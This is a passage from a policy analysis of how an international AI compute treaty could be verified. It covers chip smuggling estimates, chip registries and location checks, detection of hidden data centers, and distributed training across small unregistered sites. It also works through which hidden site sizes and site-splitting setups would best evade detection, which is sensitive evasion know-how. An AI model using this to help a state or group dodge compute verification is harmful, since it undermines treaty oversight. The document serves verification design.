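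Grunewald and Aird correctly expected bulk buyers to move more chips than shell companies. They set their overall figure below their estimate for cloud fronts partly because they had a general sense that large-scale smuggling is harder than it looks. Analysts scoring routes under a treaty will be tempted to lower their estimates for the same reason.

### What chip accounting can bound

A verifier can also add up all the AI chips ever made and subtract those whose owner it knows. Koopmanschap and Barten try this with Epoch's ownership data. They report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to a named company. Of the rest, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect that much of this remainder could also be traced, which would leave about a million chips as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

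These figures are in H100-equivalents, not numbers of physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) credits Google with around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25% of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The difference matters to an inspector, who counts physical chips, because one of Google's newest chips counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's older A100 as about 0.3.

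The bound is doubtful. Most of the remainder is probably not missing. According to the methodology Epoch AI publishes with the data, dozens of smaller cloud companies may own most of the Nvidia chips in the remainder, and Tesla alone reported 120,000 H100-equivalents. But a chip with a known owner can still disappear unnoticed, because Epoch infers ownership largely from revenue shares and analysts' estimates and does not track individual chips. An error of 1% in the 15.7 million would be 157,000 H100-equivalents, enough for many hidden clusters. A government could also hide some of the 1.12 million H100-equivalents that its own companies bought legally.

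The total also leaves out Nvidia's inventory, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, and chips from Chinese makers other than Huawei, which come to about 200,000 H100-equivalents by ChinaTalk's figures. The remainder is more useful as a check on smuggling. If the named companies hold as many chips as Epoch estimates, the smuggled chips must be part of the 3.36 million, and Epoch's median estimate of smuggled chips would be a fifth of that number.

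### Secret factories

Koopmanschap and Barten think a cheater could not make leading AI chips in a secret factory today, because such a plant is too large and complex to build unnoticed, and they expect this to hold for the coming years. This is a judgment, since they don't estimate what a secret plant would cost, but the supply chain supports it. A cheater would need lithography machines from ASML, memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron, and advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory and which no other company does on a scale comparable to TSMC's. A verifier with access to these few companies could monitor nearly all production of leading chips, and in the worst case the parties could halt it.

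The judgment weakens as the threshold falls, because a cheater could then make do with simpler chips from a smaller plant. Koopmanschap and Barten reply that such a plant would still be easier to find than the data center it supplied. Tracking chip-making equipment would also help.

Diversion from a known factory is the more realistic worry. ChinaTalk estimates that China has so far made AI chips equivalent to about 900,000 H100s. If the government had concealed 1% of them, it would have 9,000 H100-equivalents, enough to perform a run of 10^24 FLOP in about three days (own calculation). To detect this, inspectors would have to count output at the plant and compare it with deliveries of memory and packaging. Controls have failed even at the best-known chipmaker. CNAS reported in 2025 that TSMC was under investigation for its role in making chips for Huawei, which is subject to American sanctions.

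### Cost, detectability and payoff

Smuggled chips sell in China for about 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch. A thousand H100s, which would cost $31 million at the 2025 price, would therefore cost $47 million to $62 million if smuggled. CNAS cites an order of servers containing 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 per chip, which is within this range. With the same premium added to the average price in the Super Micro case, 660,000 H100-equivalents would cost roughly $18 billion to $23 billion (own calculations).

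Much of the premium is probably profit. Grunewald and Aird estimated that if smugglers only broke even, buyers would get 3% less computing power per dollar through cloud fronts and 20% less through shell companies. Both figures are very uncertain, but they suggest that a state running its own operation could pay much less than what smugglers charge.

Detectability is harder to estimate from the smuggling data. Epoch's 25% is a share of volume, not the chance that a given cheater is caught. If a cheater sends ten independent consignments and each has a 25% chance of discovery, the chance that at least one is discovered is 94%. Whether that consignment can be traced to the government depends on how many middlemen were involved.

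Discovery also takes a long time. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and inspected it in June 2025. Prosecutors were still collecting information from Nvidia, as a witness, in late 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas*. In the Super Micro case, charges came about ten months after the shipments of spring 2025. Investigators may know much earlier than the public does, and a treaty body would need less proof than a criminal court. Still, a thousand H100s can complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in a month, so a verifier working at this pace would often find the diversion after the model was finished. Under today's export controls, 10% to 25% seems a fairer guess than Epoch's upper figures for the chance of detecting a single diversion in time. By the formula for expected gain, a 25% chance deters a state only if the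 penalty would hurt it at least three times as much as success would benefit it.

The payoff can be very large. At 40% of peak speed, 660,000 H100-equivalents would perform 2.6 × 10^20 FLOP per second and could reach 10^27 FLOP, the limit in the loosest proposals, in 44 days.

| Smuggled through 2025 (H100-equivalents) | FLOP in 30 days | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 (Epoch's low end) | 3 × 10^26 | 100 days |
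| 660,000 (median) | 7 × 10^26 | 44 days |
| 1.6 million (high end) | 1.7 × 10^27 | 18 days |

(Own calculations, as if all the chips worked as one cluster.)

These chips are spread among many buyers, some of whom bought only a few dozen. ChinaTalk also doubts how well they would work in large clusters, because Nvidia would not service them, though other engineers might be able to. These doubts matter less under the reference agreement, because a cheater with 1% of Epoch's median estimate, or 6,600 H100-equivalents, would pass 10^24 FLOP in less than five days. Even if that estimate were ten times too high, there would still be enough chips for dozens of violations.

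### Tracking chips and checking where they are

The basic countermeasure is a registry that tracks every new chip from the factory, as the reference agreement would require. The United States has had nothing like this for exports. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) observed that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, had no reliable way to know where chips were supposed to be.

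CNAS proposed a registry combined with random inspections. Every six months, inspectors would take the sample described earlier, about 230 chips in a million, which is enough to notice if 10,000 are missing. The program would cost about $11 million a year for one million chips. To notice 1,000 missing chips among 20 million registered ones, the reference agreement would need about 92,000 checks a year by the same formula. If CNAS's unit costs held, these would cost around $50 million (own calculation), which is little for a treaty between great powers.

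The design needs changes to catch a state that hides chips in its own country. To save money, CNAS would let owners mail in the chosen chip at short notice, reasoning that nobody could bring a chip back from China in time. A state could fetch a chip hidden at home in an afternoon, so inspectors would have to check chips in their racks. They would also have to collect broken chips. CNAS estimates that perhaps 5% of data center chips fail each year, or 50,000 out of every million. If the registry accepted an owner's word that a chip was scrapped, a cheater could hide many diverted chips among the reported failures.

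Location checks are a cheaper way to narrow the search. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a signature no other device can produce. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometers away. The owner can delay the reply but cannot speed it up, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near the server, while a slow or missing one is only a reason to look further. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, mentions a demonstration on Nvidia H100s. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University found in September 2026 that location checks were the cheapest of the options before Congress, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

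These checks are better suited to export controls than to a treaty. Enforcing export controls only requires knowing that a chip is not in China. If China were party to a treaty, the verifier would need to know that the chip is in a particular building. Because one millisecond of delay corresponds to 100 kilometers, the method could not tell a declared site from a hidden one across town.

Audits after a sale can fill some of that gap. Nvidia's count of the servers at Megaspeed's sites revealed that chips were missing, and the $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff. An audit has to identify each chip, because smugglers can use dummy servers to deceive inspectors, as prosecutors allege they did in the Super Micro case. CNAS also recommends that owners report every resale and that the government pay whistleblowers. Enforcement has been poorly funded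 so far. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in three reported cases, more than double the bureau's annual budget for enforcing export controls.

### American chip-security law

Congress is close to requiring some of this. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to equip advanced chips with a mechanism for verifying whether they have been diverted. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the final annual defense bill, along with two other measures on chips and chip-making equipment. Congress had not yet passed that bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century. In May the Senate passed a separate bill to reward whistleblowers, according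 to Senator Warner's office (2026).

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that tracking was feasible. Nvidia has not confirmed this, and it maintains that the diversion found so far is insignificant compared with the capacity China already has. That claim is hard to reconcile with Epoch's list, in which the alleged cases alone equal about a quarter of the computing power China bought legally or made itself.

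The act is a weak model for a treaty. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's text gives the government a year to impose the requirement and accepts "periodic" site audits in place of location checks. An owner who knows the date of an audit can prepare for it. The act also does not require a way to switch off a stolen chip, and it covers only chips that go abroad, while a treaty would have to cover those inside the United States too.

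### Where a treaty would differ

Smugglers in China have little to fear from the authorities. Epoch notes that selling the restricted chips is legal there, which is why dealers can advertise them. A government that had signed a treaty would have to ban the trade and use its customs officers and police to enforce the ban. That should make diversion much harder for companies and private groups. But it would also drive the market underground, and the verifier would lose the listings and talkative dealers that half of Epoch's estimate is based on.

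The smuggling record may understate how many chips could go missing if the government itself is cheating, because its police would protect the operation. The record also contains no evidence about a cheater that already makes or owns the chips. Five American companies hold 71% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, so the US government would not need to smuggle any. A thousand H100-equivalents would be one part in 14,000 of what those companies own, and the government could pressure them to keep quiet.

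A treaty would help most with new chips, which the verifier could register at the factory. It would help much less with chips that a state acquired before signing, whether through an ordinary commercial build-up or deliberate stockpiling. China already has such a stock in its smuggled chips. Their paperwork lists owners in other countries, so nobody could check China's opening declaration against sales records, and Epoch's low and high estimates differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents. The verifier's remaining chance of detecting those chips would be to find the buildings where they run.

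## Running a hidden data center

An AI chip in storage gives off nothing that a verifier could detect from outside. A running chip draws electricity and turns nearly all of it into heat, so the building needs a power supply and a way to remove the heat. A hidden site therefore becomes easier to find once it operates, and how much easier depends mainly on its size.

### What a running site gives away

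Koopmanschap and Barten use a figure of about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, so 10,000 of them would draw about 10 megawatts (MW) day and night. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its public catalog of data centers lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with large fans beside the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators along its side, and a substation connecting it to the grid. Construction takes months or years, and even free satellite images are sharp enough to show builders clearing the land.

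Infrared images can show whether a site is in use. Scher and Thiergart note that a data center may stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day because its chips run constantly, but they doubt that satellites can distinguish AI data centers from other data centers.

Electricity records could also reveal a hidden data center, because its load is nearly flat while most commercial buildings use less power at night. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a rival state could obtain grid data through espionage and use a site's energy consumption to roughly estimate the FLOP it performs. They note that economists have similarly used electricity figures to question China's reported growth.

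Purchase records and workers could also reveal a hidden data center. Baker proposes monitoring purchases of the equipment used to build and operate data centers. Builders, electricians and technicians all learn something about the site they work on. Internet traffic is less useful because the heavy traffic between chips during training stays inside the building, as Koopmanschap and Barten observe.

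### How the signs fade with size

Koopmanschap and Barten ask which detection methods would work for data centers of 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents. Satellites, aircraft and power monitoring could each detect an unconcealed site of 100,000, which draws about 100 MW.

At 10,000 chips, the clue is cooling equipment that is too large for the building. The chips need only about 2,000 square meters of floor, but removing their 10 MW of heat takes large water-cooled chillers or an array of cooling towers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Electricity records help less at this size, because smelters, paper mills, large hospital campuses and cryptocurrency mines also draw power around the clock. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the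 country, some drawing as much as 500 MW.

The amount of cooling is probably a better clue to a data center's size than the type. Koopmanschap and Barten associate air-cooled chillers with smaller sites, but Epoch identified them at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, one of the largest in the world.

A site of 1,000 H100-equivalents draws about 1 MW, and a few ordinary air-cooled chillers can cool it. Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use the same chillers, and their electricity use can look similar. A site of 100 fits into a 12-meter shipping container, with outdoor condensers like those of many air-conditioned buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten find no distinctive sign of a site that size in images or electricity records. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of fewer than eight H100-equivalents.

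These are limits on power, and newer chips do more computation per watt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google site in Nebraska holds 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, or about 1.2 kW each. Epoch projects 904,000 on 395 MW, or 0.44 kW each, for the third quarter of 2028. With chips that efficient, a 10 MW site would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000 (own calculation). A verifier whose methods stay the same will therefore miss more and more computing power.

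### A small test of satellite images

The claim that satellites can reliably find sites above 10 MW rests on a single analysis. Joshua Clymer's Data Center Classifier (2025) is a program for recognizing data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW).

Missing all four sites proves little, because a program that could find half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The test also doesn't show at what size detection starts to fail, since it apparently included no site between 3.2 and 10 MW.

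The perfect score above 10 MW is equally hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many sites it covers. If the program found ten out of ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If it found 100 out of 100, the miss rate could be as high as 3%. They also give no false-alarm rate, and the result applies to sites that nobody was hiding. They acknowledge most of these limits and add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than open research can.

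### What Epoch found from public sources

Epoch AI's catalog, a much larger trial of what outsiders can find, lists 96 AI data centers with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, which is the power available to the computing equipment. The largest by computing capacity is Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch estimates that on 6 November 2026 the catalog covered 45% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% range of 30% to 78%. Koopmanschap and Barten had reported 15% earlier in the year.

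Epoch usually starts from a lead, such as a company announcement, a news report or a social media post. For example, it learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from The New York Times. The researchers searched satellite images of Madison County, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings by comparing them with an Amazon site in Indiana. They found other Amazon and Microsoft sites by chance while looking for a Meta site.

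To estimate a site's size, researchers count and measure its cooling fans, then check the result against permits and company statements. This method gave 210.5 MW of cooling capacity for one Google building in Omaha, almost exactly what a permit stated. It gave an unrealistic 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

A cheating state would make no announcements and publish no permits, so a verifier would lose most of the leads that Epoch starts from. Epoch warns that even without concealment it misses obscure sites and that its coverage is weak below 100 MW, though Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable at a tenth of that size. Some large sites also lack the expected signs. A standard Amazon data center can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips but has no obvious fans outside.

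Epoch concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and most of the sites it covers are in the United States, so the missing 55% is not evidence that anyone is hiding data centers. A government with access to sales records and utility data could presumably find many more sites.

### False alarms

Searching for smaller sites would produce many more false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW (enough to power 100 H100-equivalents). A test that wrongly flags 1% of innocent sites would produce 3 to 13 false alarms among the sites above 10 MW, but 100 to 300 among those above 0.1 MW.

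An inspection team that can visit one site a week needs two to six years to inspect 100 to 300 sites. Ten teams need 10 to 30 weeks. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s can reach 10^24 FLOP in about four weeks.

A second test would shorten the list, but it could remove the hidden site. Suppose each test catches half of all hidden sites, and the second wrongly flags 5% of innocent ones. If the verifier inspects only sites that both tests flag, the false alarms fall to between 5 and 15, but a hidden site has only a 25% chance of being on the list. These figures assume that the tests make independent mistakes, but satellite images and electricity records may well flag the same cold-storage warehouses, which have both heavy cooling and a flat electricity load.

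The estimate also counts only buildings known to be data centers. If a cheater's site passes for an ordinary commercial building, the verifier has to search among millions, and a 1% error rate produces 10,000 false alarms for every million buildings. Inspectors could not check that many without a tip.

### Whether a state could hide a large site

Researchers disagree about how large a data center a determined state could hide. Rahman (2026) says in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that frontier-scale data centers "cannot be hidden" because they use too much power and space. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post about a proposed agreement between the United States and China, also says giant data centers are hard to hide. It reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, which drew up the proposal, that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing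 chips, partly by using Nvidia's and TSMC's customer records.

Koopmanschap and Barten are less confident. They think verifiers cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide. They rate satellites, aircraft and power monitoring as ineffective at finding a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents if its owner is trying to hide it, and only partly effective at finding one of 100,000.

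Some of this disagreement is only about size. The largest sites today have about a million H100-equivalents, and a state that couldn't hide one of those might still be able to hide one a hundredth as large. Rahman's claim would then be true but offer little reassurance under the reference agreement, since 10,000 H100s can pass 10^24 FLOP in three days. The 98.5% estimate is also less reassuring than it sounds. If the world has about 20 million H100-equivalents, the missing 1.5% is 300,000, which together could reach 10^27 FLOP in about three months (own calculation).

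Researchers also disagree about how well concealment works. Published discussions mention building underground or inside power plants, and using private generators to keep the load out of grid records. Each of these removes one sign but tends to leave others. Satellites may show the digging, and a generator needs fuel and gives off its own heat. Scher and Thiergart note that methods of detecting underground construction are already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten reply in effect that the sensors have to be near the site, so they can confirm a suspicion but cannot search a whole country. Wasil and colleagues think heat is difficult to mask, although they list concealed cooling as a possible evasion.

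There seems to be no published trial in which one team hid a 10 MW site and another searched for it. Until someone runs one, a verifier would do better to assume that Koopmanschap and Barten are right, because wasting some inspections if they are too pessimistic is less harmful than missing a violation if Rahman is too optimistic about sites of this size.

A state may not need to hide the building, because it could call the site a cryptocurrency mine or a data center for government records. Satellites would find the site, but the verifier would need an inspection or someone who has been in the building to establish what was inside.

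### Whistleblowers and inspections

Baker and colleagues list six main layers of verification, including whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. They treat satellite images as a less robust supplement. Under the reference agreement, a technician would only have to report that the undeclared chips exist, not what they are computing.

Insiders still need a reason to take the risk. Scher suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which offers whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which three people earned $83 million in awards for exposing the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

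But those three reported a company to a government that protected them. The staff of a secret state project would be reporting their own government to foreigners, and that government might block them from contacting the verifier. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews, so that an employee doesn't have to make the first move. This could work for well-known researchers, but a verifier can't interview technicians at a site it doesn't know about.

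The chance of a leak also depends on how many people know about a site. The table shows the chance that at least one insider exposes it within two years, by blowing the whistle or working for a foreign intelligence agency.

| Site (H100-equivalents) | Assumed insiders | 0.1% chance each per year | 0.3% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 4% | 11% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 150 | 26% | 59% | 95% |
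| 100,000 | 500 | 63% | 95% | over 99% |

(Own calculations. The staff numbers and yearly chances are guesses.)

The high figures are probably too optimistic, because a state would choose its staff for their loyalty and watch them closely. Human sources, like satellites, become less useful as sites get smaller. But even a container full of chips needs someone to maintain it, so human sources may still work at sites too small to show physical signs. For sites above 10 MW, satellites have the advantage that a rival state can use them without permission, whereas aircraft need access to the other side's airspace.

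A tip is only useful if the verifier can follow it up. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a "challenge inspection" of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever requested one. Governments may fear exposing their source, or the embarrassment of finding nothing. The same right in an AI agreement could also go unused. Scher also proposes international search warrants, possibly approved by a judge whose appointment the host country has accepted. Such warrants might make inspections more routine and so easier to request.

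Inspectors who get inside should be able to settle most cases quickly. A site with 1,000 H100s holds about 125 servers of eight chips each. The owner might move the servers out during the notice period, but could hardly remove the power supply and cooling too, and satellites could watch for trucks. Scher cites as a precedent the arms control treaties from SALT I to New START, which prohibit the parties from interfering with this kind of satellite observation.

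### Scores by size

Epoch's cost model gives $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or $38,000 per H100-equivalent if each draws a kilowatt. Rahman's figures come to about $50,000 per H100, including the server and network but not the building. Adding Epoch's construction cost of $12,000 per kilowatt brings the total to about $62,000. The table uses the range of $38,000 to $62,000, which excludes any premium paid to smugglers and the cost of concealment.

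| Site (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cost | Chance of detection within two years | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | FLOP in one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | $4–6 million | 10% (5–30%) | 9.5 months | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | $40–60 million | 25% (10–60%) | 29 days | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | $400–600 million | 55% (25–90%) | 3 days | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | $4–6 billion | 85% (60–95%) | 7 hours | 1.3 × 10^27 |

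(Own estimates, at 40% of peak speed. Two years is meant to cover both building the site and training the model.)

The chances of detection are rough judgments about a state that is hiding the site. They are based on the insider table, but the figure at 100,000 is lower than the table's because the staff would share the same vetting and loyalties. Satellites and power records should offset part of that reduction at that size.

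A site of 100 H100-equivalents is very hard to find, but a year of its computing barely exceeds the reference agreement's limit. Larger sites offer a much larger gain but are more likely to be found. Suppose that each tenfold increase in computing above 10^24 FLOP is worth the same to the cheater, and that the penalty for being caught cancels out the value of one such increase. If money is no obstacle, the expected gain is then highest at 1,000 H100-equivalents, somewhat lower at 10,000 and negative at 100,000. A state that cared less than half as much about the penalty would choose 10,000 instead.

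Under the reference agreement, the most attractive sites for a cheater would therefore draw between 1 and 10 MW, and nobody has shown that satellites can detect data centers of that size. Under a ban at 10^27 FLOP, the cheater would need a site of the largest size in the table, and the verifier would probably find it before the training run finished.

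## Spreading training over many small sites

A cheater that expects the verifier to find a 1 MW building could divide its chips among many smaller sites. Under the reference agreement, sites with up to 16 H100-equivalents need no registration, and they draw too little power to stand out. A single site of this size would need years to reach the banned 10^24 FLOP, so this route works only if many sites can train one model together over ordinary internet connections.

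### How separate sites can train one model

In a data center, each group of chips usually trains on a different part of the data. After every step, the groups exchange their changes to the model's weights over connections of at least 400 gigabits per second. A typical home connection uploads at about 60 megabits per second, thousands of times slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that one exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take eight days at that speed. Training the model requires about 235,000 exchanges, which would take about 5,000 years.

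Distributed training needs far fewer exchanges. Each site trains its own copy of the model for dozens or hundreds of steps, then the sites average their changes and continue from the result. Douillard and colleagues introduced one such method, DiLoCo, in 2023. According to Epoch AI, they could leave up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance. Sites can also compress what they send, for example by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for later.

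In the largest published run of this kind, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026, *Covenant-72B*) trained a model with 72 billion weights on an average of about 17 sites at a time. The sites computed for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging changes to the weights, so their chips were busy 94.5% of the time. The model did roughly as well as Llama-2-70B, which Meta had trained in the ordinary way. It scored slightly higher on a test of general knowledge (67.1% against 65.6%) and lower on one of common sense (80.6% against 84.3%). The two models learned from different data, so the comparison does not show how much spreading the training over many sites affected performance.

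That run took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, half the level that the reference agreement bans. Each site had at least eight newer Nvidia chips, or about 18 H100-equivalents (own calculation), so the agreement would have required every site to register.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) would call this run decentralized, because outsiders contributed the chips. It reserves "distributed" for training that one organization coordinates across several places, as some AI companies already do with their large data centers. A cheating state's training would be distributed in this sense, because the state would be coordinating its own sites.

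### A violation made of legal parts

The reference agreement already forbids this route. Scher and colleagues count chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, are linked by connections faster than 25 gigabits per second, or "are networked to perform workloads together", however slow the connection.

Cheating this way would be hard to prove because a room with 16 H100s is legal. An inspector would have to show that it was being used together with other rooms, and the owner could deny it. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a post from the institute that drafted the agreement, admits that the original draft did not adequately address this threat. The drafters had chosen 25 gigabits per second because almost no connection outside a data center is that fast, and developers considered ordinary internet connections too slow for training.

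The draft also has few provisions for small sets of chips. Governments would only have to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales and notice new clusters. Scher and colleagues considered having every loose chip registered but decided against it, partly because they expect few to remain once the coalition has cataloged all the larger clusters.

### What the route would cost

Rahman, a researcher at the same institute, published a policy analysis in May 2026 that estimates the cost of training this way. Rahman used a simulator that extrapolates results from published experiments to larger runs, and did not train a model.

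The study assumes that each site stays within 16 H100-equivalents and has a 100-megabit connection, and that the verifier is actively searching. It allows two years for training. That limit comes from a formula for how long a run can usefully last before a later run, with better chips, better software and more money, would overtake it:

Longest useful run = 1 / (sum of the yearly growth rates of hardware, software and spending)

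At today's growth rates, the longest training run worth doing is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that under the agreement hardware would improve by 6% a year, software by 50% and spending by 3%. As continuous rates these add up to 0.49, which raises the limit to about two years. A cheater could therefore train for longer, though this also gives the verifier more time to detect the run.

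| Nominal size of run | Hardware cost | Sites | Equivalent run in one data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | $1.6 million | 2 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP | $31 million | 34 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 FLOP | $3.8 billion | 4,706 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

(Estimates by Rahman, before the change to the agreement described below. Staff, premises and electricity are extra.)

The second row matters more than the first. Under the optimistic assumptions of Scher and colleagues, sixteen H100s in one room could reach 10^24 FLOP in two years, so adding a second room changes little. At the same speed, the 34 sites in the second row would pass 10^24 FLOP in about ten weeks (own calculation), for a sum that any government and many companies could afford.

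### Why the payoff is smaller than it looks

Rahman applies two penalties to the sites' computing. The first is for splitting the work, because copies that train separately drift apart and averaging them wastes some of what each has learned. The waste usually grows with the number of copies. In the 34-site case, each operation contributes only 37% as much as it would in one data center.

The second penalty comes from limited memory. For any amount of computing power, there is a best balance between model size and the amount of training data. A small site cannot hold a large model, so a cheater with a lot of computing power has to train a model that is too small on far more data than it can use well.

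Equivalent run = operations performed × splitting factor × size factor

The nominal sizes in the table already include the first penalty. For the run of 10^26 FLOP, the sites perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations, which a splitting factor of 0.39 reduces to the nominal 10^26. A size factor of 0.21 then reduces that to 2.1 × 10^25. The finished model would be only as good as one trained in a single data center with 8% of the operations the sites perform. Epoch estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, was trained with about that much computing, but the cheater would have better algorithms.

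This is a poor return on $3.8 billion, which would buy about 75,000 H100s at Rahman's prices. A thousand of them in one building could perform 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in two years, more than the whole network's equivalent run (own calculation). Between the second and third rows of the table, the cost rises more than a hundredfold, but the equivalent run grows only about threefold.

Rahman thinks the second penalty is too harsh in moderate cases. A small model is cheaper to run, so developers often train one on more data than the ideal balance requires. But in the largest case the excess is about fiftyfold, far beyond what a developer would choose.

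Even the reduced payoff is large under the reference agreement, because 2.1 × 10^25 is 21 times the ban's threshold. The 34-site network would exceed that threshold about sixfold, which is equivalent to about 20 months of algorithmic progress if algorithms improve threefold per year (own calculation).

### How much is extrapolation

The splitting factors come from experiments with models of at most 16 billion weights and at most 16 copies. Rahman extends them to models 10 to 300 times larger and to up to 250 times as many copies. A run in the 10^24 FLOP row needs only about twice the computing of the Covenant run, so that row can be taken fairly literally. The 10^25 row represents about 20 times the computing of the Covenant run, and the 10^26 row about 200 times.

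Figures from Epoch AI allow a rough check of the middle row. Going from one site to eight reduced performance as much as cutting the computing by a factor of 1.5 would. If the loss continued at that rate, 34 sites would need twice the computing of a single data center to perform as well. Rahman's figure, from the simulator, is higher, at 2.7 times. But both estimates rely on the same experiments, by Charles and colleagues, so they could be wrong in the same way.

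After Rahman built the simulator, the sites in the Covenant run compressed their changes 146-fold with little apparent loss. Rahman had originally assumed 16-fold compression and then raised the assumption to match. Distributed training may therefore turn out cheaper than the table suggests, particularly if research continues.

Other assumptions favor the cheater. The simulator assumes that all sites are reliable and that new training data never runs out. Rahman says the largest runs would need tens of trillions of tokens, the words and fragments of words that models learn from. By the standard formula, the 10^26 case would need more than 200 trillion (own calculation). A cheater without that much text would have to reuse what it had, and the model would learn less from each repetition. The largest case is therefore probably worth even less than 2.1 × 10^25, and it is also the least tested.

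### The limit on memory

The finding led MIRI to change the agreement. The original draft measured clusters only by computing speed, but some chips have much more memory than an H100 for the same speed. A site could stay under the limit on speed and still hold a model two or three times as large as 16 H100s could, which reduces the second penalty. Under the new definition, a site must also register if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s.

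According to MIRI, the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires about five times as many sites. Rahman's later study gives the same fivefold figure but estimates the extra cost of a 10^25 run at roughly 50%. This difference in cost hardly matters to a government, but the additional sites are a more serious obstacle because each needs premises, equipment and someone to maintain it.

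The amendment only partly closes the loophole, although MIRI says it closes it. The cheapest arrangements in Rahman's study for 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP already comply with the memory limit, so the limit adds nothing to their cost. The cheapest one for 10^25 also complies if the sites have 300-megabit connections, at a cost of about $19 million. The equivalent run then falls to 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still more than four times the ban's threshold. A state can provide good connections, so the amendment is likely to hinder private groups more than governments.

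The limit may also become outdated. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) describes a method in which each site updates only part of the model and so needs less memory. The largest model tested had 9 billion weights, far below the scale that would matter here. If such methods worked for large models, the verifier would have to lower the limit. Scher and colleagues already allow for lowering it from 16 H100-equivalents to 8. That would roughly double the number of sites a cheater needs, but the verifier would have to keep track of smaller sets of chips.

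### Other ways to stop it

Rahman rates six countermeasures and recommends the last four.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against a state | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capping internet speeds | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low |
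| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

These are one researcher's judgments, not measurements, but it is notable that none of the six rates "high" against a state.

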